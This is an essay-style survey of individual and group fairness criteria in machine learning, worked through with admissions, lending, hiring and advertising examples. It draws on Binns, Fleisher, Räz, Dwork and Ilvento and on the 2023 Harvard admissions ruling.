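The two assumptions can both hold or both fail. Both hold if the groups are equally prepared and the test is accurate, so there is no gap in scores. Both fail if 40 points of a 100-point gap come from bias in the test and 60 from a real difference in preparation. A metric that aims to track preparation should add 40 points to the lower-scoring group's scores. Friedler and colleagues recognise that bias can add to real differences, but explain that people worried about bias often assume equality anyway because they cannot observe the construct space. These people are using "we're all equal" in place of missing evidence, and the assumption can be wrong by any amount.

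### Binns's pairing of assumptions and criteria

Binns connects his diagnosis of the conflict to these worldviews, and pairs each explanation of the gap with one individual and one group criterion.

| Explanation of the gap | Individual fairness | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Raw metric | Calibration |
| Unjust structures | Adjusted metric | Statistical parity |

The familiar conflict is between the raw metric and statistical parity. Binns points out that one can reverse the sides, so that the adjusted metric conflicts with calibration.

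He also argues that the underlying principles don't conflict. People associate individual fairness with consistency, the principle that like cases should be treated alike, and group fairness with egalitarianism, particularly luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they result from brute luck rather than people's choices. But an individual metric can be egalitarian too. If two people get the same exam score and one took the exam in a second language, a panel may reasonably judge that person better qualified. Removing the effect of luck also serves consistency, because people no longer get different results for reasons that shouldn't matter.

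A rejected applicant from B with 1590 therefore cannot object to the admission of an applicant from A with 1500 merely by pointing to the scores. Once the panel has justified the 100-point adjustment, he has to dispute the assumption behind it.

This answers the claim that the two families rest on rival principles, but the pairs in the table are only loose matches. The adjusted metric leads to statistical parity only if the adjustment closes the whole gap. If A's scores are 150 points lower and the panel attributes 100 of those points to injustice, a 50-point gap remains, and the earth mover's bound still permits different admission rates. Binns recommends statistical parity when disadvantage explains the entire gap, or when assuming that it does is the most workable option.

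The raw metric and calibration can also conflict. Suppose 80% of B students who score 1600 graduate but only 70% of A students with that score do, because A students face more barriers after they arrive. A calibrated score that uses this information must differ between the two groups, while the raw metric requires the college to treat them alike. Binns mentions such barriers.

Equal error rates are even harder to classify. Binns says that assumptions about structural discrimination could justify them. *The (Im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2021) assigns them to "what you see is what you get", because error rates are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct. That seems the better classification for admissions. If unfair barriers lower A's graduation rate, equalising errors relative to graduation treats the students those barriers kept from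 graduating as if they had not deserved a place.

### When everyone agrees about the facts

The term "unjust structures" covers very different kinds of facts. Binns's second example is a bank whose records show that women repay loans less reliably than men. This might be because clerks gave men more leeway over deadlines, or because women are more often single parents, whose expenses are less predictable. Binns would have the bank adjust for both.

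Adjusting for the clerks' leniency corrects the record and should make the bank's predictions more accurate, but adjusting for single parenthood makes them less accurate. Single parents are more likely to miss payments, even if they are not to blame. Research could establish how much each reason contributes, but not whether the bank should accept less accurate predictions in order to adjust for single parenthood.

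Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, accept Binns's reconciliation and stress that any choice of similarity metric rests on ethical values. They report Eidelson's argument that error-free decisions can still be unfair when they follow an existing pattern of inequality. A bank that lends only to wealthy people may predict repayment very well, while people from poorer families never get the chance to build a business. Schwöbel and Remmers also warn against equalising approvals without regard to the consequences, since a loan that the borrower cannot repay damages her credit and may leave her worse off than a refusal would.

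The same question arises in admissions even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose three admissions officers agree that A's schools are worse through no fault of the pupils, that this lowers the pupils' SAT scores by 100 points, and that the SAT accurately measures how ready an applicant is for college. They still disagree about how many points to add, and more data would not change their minds. One would add all 100, because nobody should lose a place over a school they did not choose. Another would add none, because schools should fix the injustice and the college should teach the students who are most ready. The third would add 50.

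Friedler and colleagues accommodate this dispute with a second reading of "we're all equal". On that reading, the groups do differ, but the college should treat them as though they didn't, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control. Both readings have the same mathematical consequences, so Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both. As a result, the formalism doesn't distinguish a factual claim about ability from a moral claim about responsibility.

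In their admissions examples, much depends on the college's purpose. A college might select for achievement at the time of application, for potential at birth, or for the abilities people would have had if their class backgrounds had been equal. They draw on John Roemer, who attributes such differences to different views about when in a person's life society should level the playing field. After that point, people are responsible for their own choices. Two admissions officers can agree on every fact about the applicants and still disagree about whom to admit, because one thinks the levelling should happen at school and the other thinks it should happen at college admission.

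Binns concedes most of this. He says that how far decision-makers must correct inequalities, or avoid compounding them, is a further and perhaps more politically fraught question.

Whether incommensurability could be involved depends on why the score is adjusted. An estimate that better schooling would have raised someone's score by 100 points needs no exchange rate between values, because it compares one score with another. The officer who adds 50 points as a compromise is weighing readiness for college against making up for past injustice, and her choice implies a rate between them. Binns's argument does not establish that a correct rate exists, but the officers' disagreement does not rule one out.

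### Two uses of race

Fleisher argues that nobody can build a similarity metric without first deciding what is fair, and supports this with a pair of imaginary universities.

One university trains its model on past decisions in which the admissions committee favoured white applicants. The model admits white applicants at higher rates than otherwise equal black applicants. It is also very accurate at picking students who will succeed, because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The other university practises affirmative action. It adds points to black applicants' SAT scores because the test may be biased and because these applicants typically have less access to test preparation, and its model learns to admit more of them.

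Both models can satisfy individual fairness. For the discriminatory model, someone could build a metric that puts a white and a black applicant with identical records far apart, because race predicts success in that setting. For the affirmative action model, Fleisher's metric puts a white applicant who scored 1400 close to a black applicant who scored 1250. Fleisher thinks even opponents of affirmative action should find the discriminatory model clearly worse, but similarity cannot explain why.

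The discriminatory model predicts accurately who will graduate, so correcting a false belief about this would not change its decisions. This makes the example stronger than an ordinary case of biased data. Rejecting the model's metric requires a moral premise, such as that a university may not count the effects of racism against the people who suffer them. Binns would agree, since he thinks judgements of task relevance already contain moral assumptions. Fleisher also concludes that individual fairness cannot define fairness, because it presupposes fairness. He doubts that developers can borrow metrics made for other purposes. Dwork and colleagues had suggested borrowing one from a system for comparing heart patients, but that metric is unlikely to contain the moral judgements that fairness requires.

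One of two replies Fleisher considers is that a metric is still useful for collecting moral judgements people have already made, and the Lipschitz condition then identifies decisions that violate them. He finds this promising for tasks where a coherent metric exists. The derivation with two metrics also suggests that if the people supplying the judgements disagree, enforcing all their judgements exactly can leave only the constant rule. Someone has to choose between the conflicting judgements, average them or allow some tolerance.

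The other reply appeals to reflective equilibrium, the method of revising general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Individual fairness might be justified as part of the set that fits together best. Fleisher answers that this could justify believing the principle without making it an informative definition, since most justified beliefs don't define anything.

### Treating applicants as individuals

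Some people object instead that the adjusted metric's 100 points are an average, so a wealthy applicant from A with private tutors gets them and a poor applicant from B gets nothing. It seems fairer to judge each person by their own circumstances.

Binns calls this ideal individual justice and argues that individual fairness does not provide it. He traces it to another remark of Aristotle's, that human behaviour is one of the things one cannot judge rightly in general terms. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. A model with a similarity metric gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, based on the outcomes of earlier people who shared them. It therefore generalises about a group, even if a very small and unnamed one. This is equally true of the raw and adjusted metrics. A college that took individual justice seriously would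 have to consider facts that the model leaves out, and might have to do without the model.

American law now draws on a version of this ideal. In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), a Supreme Court majority held that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. At Harvard, the first reader of each application scored it in six categories and could consider race in the overall score. Race was decisive for a significant percentage of admitted African-American and Hispanic applicants.

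The majority applied strict scrutiny, which permits official distinctions by race only when they are necessary for a compelling purpose. It found the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, commendable but too vague for a court to measure. It also objected that the programmes had no logical end point and relied on stereotypes about how members of a race think. It rejected the claim that race never counted against anyone, reasoning that places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others.

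A public university, or a private one that takes federal money, can therefore no longer add 100 points to a score because of an applicant's race. It also cannot aim for a fixed racial balance, which the Court called "patently unconstitutional". For race, the law excludes both the adjusted metric and statistical parity as an admissions target, the two criteria that Binns assigns to unjust structures. The Court did not find that test scores are accurate or that the gaps between groups are fair.

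Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected his or her life, such as through discrimination or inspiration. They must tie any credit to that person's character or ability to contribute, such as the courage and determination a student showed in overcoming discrimination. Universities may not use such essays to bring back the system that the Court struck down, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) noted. They may also weigh factors other than race, including applicants' socioeconomic background, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. An adjusted metric that adds points for poverty is therefore legally different from one that adds them for race, even if many of the same people benefit.

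The limits of the essay exception remain in dispute. In August 2026 the Justice Department accused Duke University's law school of favouring Black applicants. Fortune's *DOJ accuses Duke law school of favoring Black applicants* (2026) quotes Harmeet Dhillon of the department as saying that using "diversity" essay questions to identify preferred races is still illegal. On 1 October the Justice Department (2026) announced a finding that the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles, had discriminated against white and Asian applicants to its 2023, 2024 and 2025 classes. Neither the accusation nor the finding is a court ruling on how much weight a college may give to an essay about race.

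## Hiring scores that treat similar people alike and are still unfair

Even with the right similarity metric, individual fairness permits decisions that nearly everyone would call unfair. Fleisher gives two examples. In the first, the admissions system recommends rejecting every applicant, including those who could succeed at college. In the second, a system scores defendants on their risk of reoffending and gives similar defendants similar scores. Its creators then raise every score by the same large amount, for no reason. The differences between the scores don't change, so the system still meets the Lipschitz condition, but every defendant now looks more dangerous.

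Anyone can produce more cases like these by taking a rule that treats similar people alike and making everyone's outcome worse by the same amount without justification. Fleisher concludes that treating similar people alike is at most necessary for fairness, so it cannot define fairness.

Two anonymous reviewers suggested replying that these people suffer a wrong other than unfairness, such as injustice. Fleisher doubts that one can separate the two, since on John Rawls's influential view justice is fairness. On many accounts, treating people fairly also means treating them in ways one can justify to them, and nobody could justify these decisions to the people they affect. A rejected applicant who complained of unfairness would be using the word correctly. Even if the reply worked, individual fairness would permit plainly wrong decisions, so it would matter less to anyone trying to make machine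 learning ethical.

The reply has some support from computer science. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, postulate that fairness always involves a comparison between people. They imagine a student who is rejected by a university and later graduates with distinction from a similar one. The first university may have made a mistake. The student's complaint of unfairness is more convincing if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades. On this view, rejecting everyone looks more like a mistake about the good applicants than like unfairness. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "fairness", but Fleisher's last answer holds either way, because an employer who checks only individual fairness will miss both of his cases.

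### Reshaping a hiring score

Rejecting everyone is also a poor way to discriminate, Räz (2023) notes in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, because it need not put any group at a relative disadvantage and is very costly for an employer who needs staff. Räz looks for subtler manipulations that harm one group more than another while the score still meets the Lipschitz condition.

The method is to start with a score M that meets the condition and put every score through a second function φ. If φ never increases the distance between two scores, the new score also meets the condition:

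|φ(Mx) − φ(My)| ≤ |Mx − My| ≤ d(x, y)

The left-hand inequality is the assumption about φ, and the right-hand one is the Lipschitz condition for the original score. An earlier version of the paper, *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022), adds that no other functions preserve the condition. This is true if φ has to work for every score and metric. A function that stretches a gap from 1 to 2 still satisfies the condition if the metric allows a gap of 3, but violates it if the metric allows only 1.

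Here is what several such functions do to five candidates.

| Function | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: subtract 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Reflection at 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Contraction: halve | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Local contraction of 5–7 to 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Fold on 5–7 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A translation moves every score by the same amount, as in Fleisher's risk scores, but it can still target a group. If the pass mark is 5 and most candidates from one group scored 5 or 6, subtracting 2 from every score fails those candidates and still passes anyone who scored 7 or more. Räz concedes that this also fails everyone else with a 5 or 6, and that an employer who shifted the scores would probably shift the pass mark too.

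A reflection reverses the whole ranking, which ruins any score that was reasonably accurate. A contraction shrinks all distances by at least some fixed factor. Repeated halving, for example, moves all the scores toward zero, and in the limit everyone gets the same score. A local contraction erases differences in one range only. If that range is 5 to 7 and a group has many members in it, the better ones lose their advantage over the weaker ones. Räz thinks contractions that keep candidates in order may be more of a problem than reversals, because checking the ranking will not reveal them. They could also arise innocently, when someone rescales the scores.

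Folding does the most damage to the ranking while leaving part of it intact. On the interval from 5 to 7 the formula is

φ(x) = x if x is below 5

φ(x) = 10 − x if x is between 5 and 7

φ(x) = x − 4 if x is above 7

If the scores are printed along a strip of paper and the strip is folded at 5 and at 7, two marks can move closer together but not farther apart, because the paper does not stretch. The candidate who scored 7 now has 3 and ranks below the candidate who scored 4. An employer with one vacancy would hire the candidate who scored 5, the second worst of the five, even though every pair of candidates would still pass the Lipschitz test.

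Suppose two candidates from group A both scored 7, while two from group B scored 5 and 9, so both groups average 7. After the fold, both A candidates have 3 and both B candidates have 5, so a pass mark of 4 excludes all of A. Statistical parity would have prevented this, and Räz concludes that one has to enforce it separately. The fold hurts one group more than the other only if their scores are distributed differently.

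An employer can also manipulate the metric. Suppose the data on each applicant include something unique, such as a fingerprint, and the metric puts any two different people at distance 1. No two people's treatment can differ by more than 1, so every rule meets the condition. Räz takes this as a counterexample to Binns's claim that individual fairness is incompatible with individual justice, since the rule may treat each person as a separate case. But the rule may also treat each person arbitrarily. The example therefore shows that the two are compatible, but not that individual fairness helps bring about individual justice.

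### Never favouring the less qualified

The 2022 version of Räz's paper suggests that, where the predictions have an order, one could require a new score to preserve it. This would exclude reflections and folds, though not translations or order-preserving contractions. A criterion based on merit also excludes them. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, call it unfair to prefer one person to another who is at least as well qualified. Let q(x) be an applicant's true quality, meaning the payoff one can expect from choosing that person, and π(x) the applicant's chance of being chosen. Then

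π(x) > π(y) only if q(x) > q(y)

It follows that equally good applicants must have equal chances. Joseph and colleagues note that this consequence by itself is a special case of the 2012 definition, with expected payoff as the natural metric. Their algorithm does not need the payoffs in advance. It learns them from the results of repeated choices among k options, and it has to be fair with high probability in every round while it learns.

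Joseph and colleagues prove that this kind of fairness slows learning, even though choosing the best applicant is both fair and profitable. Suppose a loan officer has sorted applicants into categories and estimates from the records so far that the repayment rate is 60–80% for category A, 50–65% for B and 40–55% for C. B might be better than A, so the officer must give A and B equal chances. C might be better than B, so those two must also have equal chances. The officer therefore has to give A and C the same chance, although A is clearly better.

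With k categories, ordinary algorithms begin to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k, while fair ones need a number proportional to k³. Going from two categories to ten therefore multiplies the rounds needed by 5 for ordinary algorithms and by 125 for fair ones. Fair algorithms can need far more rounds when applicants have individual features. If people repay only when they meet all of several unknown conditions, such as having a degree and no earlier defaults, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to pools of any size, without fixed groups, and keeps the rule that an algorithm may prefer one person to another only when it is certain that the first is better.

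Fleisher objects that oppression affects who has merit, so a method that rewards merit will probably reproduce the biases that fairness research is meant to reduce. Joseph and colleagues can answer part of this objection. Their model lets the link between an application and the applicant's quality differ between populations, so a college could give SAT scores less weight in a wealthy population that hires tutors. This corrects a misleading measure of merit, but it doesn't help someone whose worse schooling has actually left them less prepared, which is the case that divided the three admissions officers.

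Fleisher also describes the approach as ensuring that people with greater merit always do better. The definition is weaker than that, because it forbids only giving someone with less merit a better chance than someone with more. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies it, and so would rejecting everyone, if the algorithm were allowed to choose nobody.

### Comparing groups by their base rates

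Eva keeps the idea behind the Lipschitz condition but applies it to groups. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their expected base rates:

average score of a − average score of b = base rate of a − base rate of b

In the first hiring example, the base rates are 50% for men and 20% for women, so the men's average score must be 0.3 higher. Eva splits this requirement into two halves. The first, that the gap between the average scores be no larger than the gap between the base rates, is the group counterpart of the Lipschitz condition. The second, that it be no smaller, is the group counterpart of an inverse Lipschitz condition, D(Mx, My) ≥ d(x, y), which requires the difference in how two people are treated to be at least as large as the difference between them. Eva finds both halves equally compelling. As an example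 of the second, if women reoffended much less often than men, it would be manifestly unfair to predict similar rates for both.

Imposing both individual conditions would fix the exact distance between any two people's scores. If the original hiring scores already matched the metric, this would rule out contractions and folds. It would still allow translations and reflections, so a reversed ranking would pass.

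The main argument for moving to groups is that there is no principled way to measure how similar two individuals are. Eva's example is a model that predicts who will like the next James Bond film. One could train a second model to find the traits that predict this and measure similarity by those traits. But then someone has to check that the second model is fair, and using the Lipschitz condition for that would require another metric. Several equally accurate models may also rely on different traits and so produce different metrics. Letting the people concerned choose the metric doesn't solve this, since an optimistic member of an ethnic minority might pick one that ignores racial bias. Comparing two groups only requires knowing what share of each likes the film.

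This avoids having to decide how much of one trait makes up for a lack of another, which is an advantage if the values behind the traits have no common measure. It still requires moral choices, because someone has to select the groups and the outcome. As with equal error rates, the criterion is of little use if the recorded outcome is biased. Eva replies that statistical criteria are for judging predictions, and that someone can consistently accept a prediction as fair and still favor disadvantaged people when acting on it.

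The four candidates from groups A and B show how the criteria differ. Suppose the original scores are accurate, so that a candidate with a 7 has a 70% chance of doing well, and both groups have an expected base rate of 70%. The distance between two candidates is the difference between their original scores. A higher new score gives a candidate a proportionally higher chance of getting the job.

| New scores | A (7, 7) | B (5, 9) | Lipschitz condition | Never favour the less qualified | Base rate tracking |
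|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | met | met | met |
| Subtract 2 | 5, 5 | 3, 7 | met | met | met |
| Reflection at 7 | 7, 7 | 9, 5 | met | broken | met |
| Fold on 5–7 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | met | broken | broken |
| Only the 9 gets the job | 0, 0 | 0, 10 | broken | met | broken |

All three criteria miss the two manipulations that resemble Fleisher's examples because the criteria only compare people or groups with each other. The employer can detect these manipulations only by comparing the scores with how candidates perform, for example by noticing that 70% of them do well when the average score predicts 50%.

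The reflection swaps the two B candidates and leaves B's average unchanged. Eva admits that base rate tracking misses swaps of this kind, and that the Lipschitz condition can catch them if other candidates resemble the two who were swapped. In this example nobody else scored near 5 or 9, so the Lipschitz condition misses the swap too. Eva replies that this advantage means little until someone supplies a metric, that a swap within B need not treat B worse than A, and that equal error rates or calibration would detect many swaps at once. However, he cites a proof that, in all but trivial settings, full base rate tracking can't be combined with equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups.

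### The difference between 79 and 80

The last row of the table shows a real conflict between individual fairness and merit. Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 80, and the metric puts candidates ten marks apart at distance 1. Candidates with 79 and 80 are only 0.1 apart, but one certainly fails and the other certainly passes, which violates individual fairness. Yet if the exam measures merit accurately, nobody has favoured a worse candidate over a better one.

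Moving the pass mark only moves the problem to another pair of candidates. If there are candidates at every mark, a yes-or-no rule that treats similar candidates alike cannot give different answers at neighbouring marks, so it must give everyone the same answer. Ben-David and colleagues state the general result that, on a continuous, connected range of applicants, only constant yes-or-no rules meet the Lipschitz condition. Only a useless rule satisfies both sides of this conflict, which would arise even if everyone agreed exactly on how to trade merit against similar treatment.

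Lotteries can reduce the conflict. The college could let the chance of passing rise steadily from zero at 75 marks to certainty at 85, so that a candidate with 79 has a 40% chance and one with 80 has a 50% chance. This meets the Lipschitz condition and never gives a worse candidate a better chance. But if the college makes a separate draw for each candidate, there is a 20% chance that the one with 79 passes and the one with 80 fails. The college can avoid this by drawing a single pass mark at random between 75 and 85 for everybody. Each candidate's chances stay the same, and no one passes while a better candidate fails. But if the draw produces a pass mark of 79.3, the candidate with 79 still fails and the one with 80 passes. The number of people who pass also depends on the draw, which a college with a fixed number of places may not be able to accept.

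Age limits raise the same problem outside machine learning. Fleisher reports that Benjamin Johnson and Richard Jordan used a distance metric to formalise the maxim of treating like cases alike. They found that this version forbids sharp limits such as a minimum driving age, because someone a day too young to drive is almost identical to someone who has just reached the minimum age. Weaker versions without a metric allow such limits but do little to promote justice. A 2018 abstract of their work, *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, calls the maxim "always either unhelpful or pernicious".

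Johnson and Jordan's *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?* (2025) rejects the charge that the maxim is empty. Johnson and Jordan derive from it both Aristotle's principle that shares should be proportional and Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity in law. They object instead that it settles far more cases than anyone would want, often in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable. Both objections can be right, because the maxim decides nothing until someone says which cases are alike, and may then decide too much.

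A defender of individual fairness could put a large distance between people just above and just below an age limit, but then the metric merely repeats the law. It seems better to admit that age limits serve other purposes. Everyone knows the limit in advance, and an official can check it against a birth certificate. But Berg notes in *Bright Lines in Juvenile Justice* that when US Supreme Court decisions use age as an imperfect proxy for culpability to limit punishments for juveniles, some juveniles get less punishment than they deserve. A court that accepts this result puts a clear rule or protection for the young ahead of exact desert in those cases, but that doesn't show whether there is a precise rate for trading one against the other.

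### Who has a complaint

If a score of 79 fails and 80 passes, the Lipschitz condition identifies the pair but not which of the two has a complaint. Ben-David and colleagues argue that any meaningful notion of individual fairness must specify who is worse off, since a person seeking redress has to show harm. They also require that unfairness be provable with a bounded amount of evidence. Two people are enough to prove a breach of the Lipschitz condition or of the merit criterion, and adding more people doesn't undo it. A breach of statistical parity can't be proved this way, because adding or removing one person can change the verdict.

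They propose a further criterion, which they had not found in earlier work. If an employer accepts someone with 60 marks and five years' experience and someone with 80 marks and one year, it should also accept someone with 70 marks and three years, who is exactly halfway between them. More generally, it should accept anyone whose features are a weighted average of those of accepted applicants. With two features, at most four people are needed to prove a violation. The criterion makes sense only if more of each feature consistently helps or consistently hurts. It also needs a meaningful scale for marks and another for experience, but it doesn't need to specify how many marks a year of experience is worth. A similarity metric does, because it combines both into a single number.

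Since real classifiers are rarely perfectly fair, Ben-David and colleagues also look for ways to compare imperfect ones. Suppose 100 people are all similar and an employer accepts only one. One measure is the share of people who can point to someone similar with a better result, which here is 99%. Another is the share of decisions that would have to change to make the rule fair, which is 1%, because rejecting the accepted applicant is enough. That change harms one person, helps nobody and results in Fleisher's system that rejects everyone.

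Another method avoids choosing a measure. It counts one classifier as at least as fair as another if every piece of evidence against the first is also evidence against the second. This leaves many classifiers unranked. For example, if one wrongs Ann relative to Bob and the other wrongs Carol relative to Dan, the method can't rank them, because neither set of evidence contains the other. Ben-David and colleagues call such classifiers incomparable, but they are not incomparable in Chang's sense, because someone who thinks that Ann lost a job and Carol only an interview can still judge the first classifier worse.

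## Two advertisers competing for the same person

A website with room for one ad must choose between advertisers who want to reach people for different reasons. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that the outcome can be unfair to individuals even when every advertiser treats similar people alike.

Suppose Maya and Tom are equally suited to a job, and Maya has just had a baby. The employer's metric puts them at distance 0. A seller of baby goods has a different task, and its metric puts them at distance 1 because only Maya is likely to buy a pram. The employer bids to show its ad to both, while the seller bids only for Maya. Both bidding rules meet the Lipschitz condition. But the seller bids more, so Maya sees the job ad with probability 0 and Tom sees it with probability 1.

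Dwork and Ilvento call the requirement that fails here multiple task fairness. It applies the Lipschitz condition to each task separately, after the competition:

|P(x sees ad i) − P(y sees ad i)| ≤ dᵢ(x, y), for every task i and every pair x and y

The gap is smaller when the advertisers bid less predictably. If the seller always wins when both bid, a person's chance of seeing the job ad is (1 − p)p′, where p is the chance that the seller bids for that person and p′ is the chance that the employer does. If the employer bids for Maya and Tom 80% of the time each, and the seller bids for Maya 60% of the time and for Tom 10%, Maya sees the job ad 32% of the time and Tom sees it 72% of the time.

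Letting the employer win instead would help Maya but create the same problem for the baby-goods ad. Suppose Ines also has a new baby but lacks the qualifications for the job, so the employer doesn't bid for her. For the seller's purposes, she and Maya are identical, yet only Ines would see the baby-goods ad.

The general theorem covers any method the site might use to break ties, including one that is random or differs from person to person. For every such method, there are two rules that are individually fair alone but violate multiple task fairness together. The theorem's stated condition is that each metric puts some pair of people at a distance strictly between 0 and 1. When one advertiser always wins, the proof actually requires a pair whom the winner's metric separates and the loser's metric puts less than 1 apart. The stated condition doesn't quite guarantee such a pair, but almost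 any two real tasks will have one, as the example of Maya and Tom shows.

Not every pair of fair rules clashes. If the seller bid equally often for everyone, the employer's ad would still reach similar people at similar rates. To see how common violations might be, Dwork and Ilvento simulated 100 students who could each get one invitation, to a seminar or to a free pizza lunch at the same hour. When the seminar always took priority, 23% of pairs violated the Lipschitz condition for pizza. Tossing a coin whenever a student qualified for both reduced the size of the violations, but 20.5% of pairs still violated the condition for pizza, and 14% now violated it for the seminar too.

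The students' suitability for each event was random, so these percentages are weak evidence about real advertising. For real-world evidence, Dwork and Ilvento cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of ads for careers in science and technology. The ads were meant to be gender-neutral but reached men and women unevenly, because other advertisers were competing hard for the attention of some groups. An employer who wanted men for a technical job could also cause this effect on purpose, by advertising a single team management opening to the many women qualified for it so that they never saw the ad for the technical job.

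### Drawing the task first

Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to pick the task at random, with the same odds for everyone, before looking at the person. The site then runs only that task's rule and leaves the slot empty if the rule doesn't select the person. If wᵢ is the chance of drawing task i, a person who would have seen ad i with probability pᵢ now sees it with probability wᵢpᵢ. This multiplies the gap between any two people's chances of seeing ad i by wᵢ, which is at most 1, so a rule that met the Lipschitz condition on its own still meets it.

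| How the site fills the slot | Maya sees job ad | Tom sees job ad | Maya sees baby-goods ad | Tom sees baby-goods ad | Ads shown, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller wins | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Coin toss if both bid | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Task drawn first, even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The draw gives Maya and Tom the same chance of seeing the job ad, but the seller reaches Maya half as often as before, and Tom's slot is empty half the time. With the draw, the organisers in the simulation lost about 50% of the value of their invitations. Raising every student's chance of an invitation by 10% cut the loss to about 40%.

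The losing advertiser can also correct for the competition. In the version with percentages, Maya's slot is free for the employer 40% of the time and Tom's 90%. If the employer considers Tom only four times in nine and Maya every time, both see the job ad 32% of the time. This lowers Tom's chance of seeing the ad to Maya's, and it requires the employer to know how the seller behaves. The correction fails when someone's slot is never free. In the original example, the employer could achieve equality only by never advertising to Tom.

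An auditor who looked only at the employer's corrected rule would conclude that it discriminated against people without children. Dwork and Ilvento therefore argue that testing one component can't establish whether a system is fair.

### Group criteria in combined systems

Group criteria have the same weakness. Dwork and Ilvento study conditional parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups among people with the same qualifications:

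P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Z = z) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Z = z), for every level of qualification z

Statistical parity is the special case of conditional parity in which everyone counts as equally qualified. Two rules can each satisfy conditional parity on their own but violate it when they compete, for example when the seller of household goods outbids the employer more often for women than for men. Choosing the task at random before applying its rule fixes this as well.

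It is more worrying when the criterion holds but some qualified people never see the job ad. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job, 30 of the women are new mothers, and a baby-goods seller outbids the employer for all the new mothers and nobody else. The employer tries to reach half of each group but reaches 50 men and only 35 women. It notices the gap and bids more for women until it reaches 50. The rates are now equal, but all 50 women come from the 70 who are not new mothers. The employer may be unable to detect this, because collecting data on parental status may be illegal. The outcome would violate individual fairness, given a metric that puts equally qualified women at distance zero.

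The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose half of group A is certain to get into a college and the other half has a 50% chance, while everyone in group B has a 75% chance. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies to two such colleges, the share admitted to at least one is 87.5% in A and 93.75% in B. Conditional parity now fails, even though the chances of any two applicants who differed before are now closer.

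Applying to more colleges can also widen the gap between two students' chances. If one student has a 50% chance at each college and another has a 1% chance, applying to two raises their chances of at least one place to 75% and about 2%, so the gap grows from 49 points to 73. A fair admissions rule and a fair financial aid rule can also produce an unfair result when a college combines them. If it admits ten equally able students and offers each the same chance of full aid, those with money can attend regardless, while the rest can attend only if they receive aid.

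### Choosing exactly twenty people

A college with 20 places can't decide on each applicant independently, because it might admit 15 or 25. Dwork and Ilvento propose shuffling the applicants and applying a fair rule to each in turn until the places are full. If the number of applicants left ever equals the number of places left, the college admits them all. Dwork and Ilvento prove that this procedure never widens the gap between two people's chances of admission.

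It can waste places, though, because if the rule accepts very few people, most places go to whoever happens to be at the end of the list. Another method is to draw a whole class at once, giving better odds to classes whose members have higher chances under the rule. That should select better students, but there are more than four quadrillion ways to choose 20 people from 60.

The shuffle matters because people with friends at a company often hear about its vacancies first. Suppose an employer must fill exactly 20 jobs and decide on each applicant immediately, without knowing how many will come. It has to hire the first 20, because there might not be any more. The 21st has no chance, even if nearly identical to someone who was hired, so no rule is fair when someone else controls the order.

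Quotas can also make fairness impossible. Suppose a college admits 20 of 60 applicants, and half the class must pay full tuition to cover the college's costs. Only 10 applicants can pay it, and each has five equally able counterparts among the other 50. The college must admit all 10, which leaves 10 places for the other 50, so at least two equally able applicants have chances of admission that differ by 80 percentage points or more. A quota of one sixth, which statistical parity would require here, does not cause this problem.

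### Who sets the threshold

*Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem in how researchers test for fairness in multi-task learning, where one model makes several kinds of prediction from a shared internal representation of the data. A hospital's model might predict both whether patients will die and how long they will stay. Researchers allow predictions to differ by up to some threshold and count any larger difference as unfair.

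The threshold is commonly calculated from distances inside the model being tested. A model that spreads out its internal representation gets a more lenient threshold and can look fairer without making more consistent predictions. On one set of hospital records, the average thresholds for four training methods ranged from 0.275 to 0.416. A gap of 0.4 between two predictions would fail under the strictest of these thresholds and pass under the most lenient.

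Ding and colleagues recommend choosing one threshold for each dataset in advance and using it for every model. On a second set of records, doing so moved one method from last of seven to first. Their own training method stayed fifth, which makes the recommendation more credible. However, on a dataset of indoor images, their method had by far the lowest measured unfairness.

Their test compares one person's score on one task with another person's score on a different task, so it differs from multiple task fairness and wouldn't directly check whether Maya and Tom had the same chance of seeing the job ad.

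### When people want different ads

Fairness in every task can leave everyone worse off. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, describe two people with identical job qualifications and credit records, one looking for a job and the other for a credit card. Showing each of them either a job ad or a credit card ad at random satisfies multiple task fairness, but both would be happier if each saw the ad they wanted.

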